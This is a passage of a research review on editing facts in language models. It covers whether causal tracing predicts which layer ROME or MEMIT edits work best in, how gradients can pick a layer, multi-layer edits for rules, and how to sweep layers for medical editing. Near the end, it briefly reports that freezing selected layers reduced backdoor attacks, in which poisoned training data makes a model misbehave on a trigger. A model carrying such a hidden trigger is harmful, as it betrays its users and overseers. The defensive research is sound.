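A fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. It should have been positive if facts are easiest to replace where the model stores them. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 gave an average score of 99%. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

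ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. An edit at the subject's position in the last layer can't affect the final position, because no later attention layer can carry the change there. At the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues also tested four other goals: restoring the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy, erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer despite a noisy subject. They tried other editing methods too, including fine-tuning one layer or five. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its contribution was clearest when the edit had to work on a noisy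 subject, which is the task most like causal tracing. The main result also held with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with scores based on paraphrases. The evidence against using tracing to choose a layer for each fact is strong, though it covers only simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 14–18 together add 3 to the score of an outdated answer. If an edit at layer 6 eventually adds 8 to the score of the new answer, the model will prefer the new answer, even though the old one came from the later blocks and they still supply it. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Hase and colleagues find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's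 layers badly damages the model.

*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting edits, and its case study on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL fits the idea of an override. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa among the top ten decoded words was "Cape" at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24. The edited model seems to reach its answer by a different route, rather than by the old route with a new fact inserted. Editing layer 7, the layer identified by tracing, gave similar results. This is a single example read with the logit lens, so it illustrates the explanation but does not establish it.

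If an edit can work by overriding a fact, its success is also weaker evidence of where the fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* develops a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location, and gives an example in which the editing evidence looks strong but the localisation is wrong. Editing a single layer successfully therefore doesn't confirm that the fact is stored there. Researchers would at least have to show that the same edit fails at other layers.

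### How precisely tracing identifies a layer

For a single fact, the traced layer can depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three prompts:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

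One prompt about the Space Needle pointed to layer 14 and another to layer 18. The test covered only a few facts, and the results tended to fall in the same region of the model. Averaging over several wordings would probably give a stable region, but a recommendation based on one prompt could easily be four layers off in either direction.

Locating a region of layers may be enough for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared average tracing effects with average editing success across groups of four neighbouring layers in two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Unreliable tracing probably does not explain the difference, because two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98).

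In Dream, editing continued to work well in layers far beyond the traced region. Tracing therefore identified good layers but missed others that were about as good, which matters very little to someone making an edit. The correlations in Dream compare layers after averaging over facts, whereas those in GPT-J compare facts edited at the same layer. Tracing can therefore help with choosing a default region without helping to adjust that choice for each fact.

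Localisation has been more helpful for choosing a token position than for choosing a layer. The diffusion study tested edits at several positions in five diffusion models, and the last token of the subject worked best in all of them. In DiffuLLaMA, edits succeeded 96% of the time at that token, 33% at the next token and never at the final position. Tracing had pointed to the subject's last token in most of the models. The exception was DiffuGPT, where tracing pointed to the subject's first token, although edits succeeded 62% of the time there and 91% at the subject's last token.

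### Choosing the layer by gradients

If one layer works well for most facts, there is no need to locate each fact separately. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. For LLaMA2-7B on ZSRE, a set of factual questions, editing the single layer produced the new answer with 96.7% accuracy, against 96.9% for the best layer per fact. The largest reported gap was about 8 points, for Gemma3-12B on biographical text. That gap overstates the loss from using a single layer, because the researchers picked the best layer for each fact after seeing which edits had worked.

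They also propose a method for finding such a layer without making any edits. For each layer L, it calculates the gradient g of the loss on the old answer and the gradient g′ of the loss on the new one, and adds up their dot products over a set of facts:

score(L) = Σ g · g′

A layer with the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2) scores 8 for that fact. The researchers show that a high score guarantees a small change in the layer's weights can lower the loss on the new answer. But a low score does not mean the layer needs a large change. With the gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4), the score is 0, yet the required change is smaller than in the first example because the new answer's gradient is longer. The method also needs tuning, because it discards layers with extreme scores using a cut-off that varies between experiments.

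The table compares four ways of choosing a layer for ZSRE. The figures average four scores: giving the new answer, giving it to a paraphrase, leaving unrelated answers alone, and answering related questions correctly. (For GPT-2 XL, the paper's own overall figures for the first three rows are lower than the averages of its four scores, but the order is the same.)

| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
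|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three layers) | 0.724 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| Causal tracing | 0.789 | 0.855 | 0.751 |
| Gradients | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.782 |
| Trying every layer on a tenth of the data | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.826 |

Causal tracing beat random choice in all three models, so it gives some useful information about where to edit. The gradient method did better still, though not on every dataset. On recent facts from Wikipedia, tracing scored slightly higher in LLaMA2-7B (0.746 against 0.745). Trying every layer gave the best result in each model, but only by a small margin in LLaMA2-7B. Tracing sometimes took about as long as this full search, while the gradient method was 30 to 60 times as fast.

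The best layer also depends on the purpose of the edit. For GPT-2 XL on ZSRE, it was layer 19 for the exact prompt, 17 for paraphrases and 29 for related questions. Edits to layer 47, the last, were best at leaving unrelated answers unchanged, probably because they have little effect on anything. However, a layer chosen on one dataset usually worked on another, with an average loss of about 2 points on the exact prompt. None of the datasets was medical, but the result suggests that a default found with general facts is a reasonable starting point.

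### Rules that need edits at two depths

The best argument for editing the layers that tracing identifies comes from knowledge that can be expressed in several forms. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. A medical equivalent would be a rule for calculating a dose from body weight, which the model should be able to state and apply to a 12 kg child.

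In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions had their largest tracing effects in layers 2–4 and instances in layers 13–15. Three other models showed the same order. The researchers therefore edited formulas and descriptions in early layers and instances in middle layers, using a method based on MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. The results for Qwen2-7B show how much each step contributed:

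| Editing procedure | Rule consistent across its forms | Rule applied correctly to numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, treating each form as a separate fact | 19.6% | 39.9% |
| Edits for all three forms in the same layers | 82.5% | 50.6% |
| Formulas and descriptions early, instances in the middle | 84.9% | 63.9% |
| As above, with one shared edit for formulas and descriptions | 87.6% | 64.6% |

Consistency rose by 68 points overall, but 63 of those came before the researchers used the traced depths. Most of the gain probably comes from editing the three forms together. The traced depths helped with numerical instances, adding 13 points in this model and 5 in LLaMA-3-8B.

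Even that gain may not depend on the particular depths, because splitting the edits between two groups of layers may also reduce interference among them. Swapping the groups, with instances edited in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones, would separate the two explanations, but the study does not report this comparison. Its results therefore show that editing two locations works better than editing one for this task, but only suggest that tracing identified the right locations.

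### Fine-tuning and freezing chosen layers

Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it changes many weights over many examples and can spread a change across layers. To justify training only the "medical" layers, a researcher would have to compare the results with those from training an equal number of random layers and from training the whole model. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) provide part of such a test in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, although they did not choose layers by domain.

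In one study, researchers fine-tuned five models on each of five datasets, which included mathematics problems, science questions and general instructions. To find which layers' changes mattered, they restored small groups of layers in the fine-tuned model to their original weights and measured how much the loss rose. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average correlations between 0.61 and 0.87 depending on the model. The layers that matter most in fine-tuning therefore seem to depend more on the model than on the subject, which is a reason to doubt that medicine needs its own set.

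The researchers could also predict these layers before fine-tuning by comparing each layer's hidden states with those of neighbouring layers, using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment. Layers where the hidden states changed most tended to matter later. In models that had already had some instruction training, the rank correlation between similarity and the rise in loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. It was much weaker in the base version of LLaMA-2-7B (−0.31 to 0.15), so the method may fail on a model that has only had pretraining.

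Training the predicted layers reduced the loss faster and further than training layers with small changes. Freezing the predicted layers during fine-tuning lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by up to 40%. In these attacks, poisoned training examples teach a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. These results show that the choice of layers can matter for fine-tuning. But the comparison was with the layers predicted to matter least, which are easier to beat than a random set, and the predicted layers were selected using a general property of the model. The results therefore do not support training a layer because its heads attend to medical terms or because a probe works well there.

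### Sweeping the layers

The safest way to choose a layer is to try the intended change at different depths on a small validation set. The diffusion study tested every group of four neighbouring layers this way, using 500 facts reserved for this, and ranked the groups by how often the edit worked on the original prompt and on paraphrases. It left unrelated facts out of the ranking because the groups that preserved them best tended to be those where the edit had barely worked. A medical study should still set a minimum for how well unrelated facts are preserved and reject any layers that fall below it.

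In a 32-layer model, there are 29 such groups. A method like MEMIT can insert all 500 facts at once, so the full sweep takes 29 edits. If each edit takes a lot of compute, the researcher can first test the group that tracing or gradients suggest, along with seven or eight others spread across the model, and then search around the best one. With 100 facts and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 points, so a 2-point lead could be due to chance. As with any selected layer, the final score should come from a separate test set.

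Edits can fail for reasons unrelated to the choice of layer. In LLaDA, edits to the same layers succeeded 92% of the time when the new answer was one token long but only 27% when it was four tokens long. Preparing the edit on partly completed answers raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73%. Benz and colleagues also reproduced a known fault in the original ROME, which can severely damage a model when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. One such edit, with "China" as the subject, raised the model's perplexity about 50-fold. An edit with "Asthma" as the subject could cause the same problem if the word starts the prompt and the tokenizer keeps it whole. R-ROME, a corrected version, avoids this fault.

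For fine-tuning, the sweep can use short training runs on the same medical data. The comparison needs runs on the located layers, runs on several random sets of layers, and one run that trains every layer. Except for that last run, each should train the same number of layers. All runs should use the same number of steps, with a learning rate chosen separately for each group of layers. Each trained model should then be tested on both medical and general questions. If training the located layers raises medical scores no more than training the random sets does, and lowers general scores just as much, there is no reason to choose the located layers.
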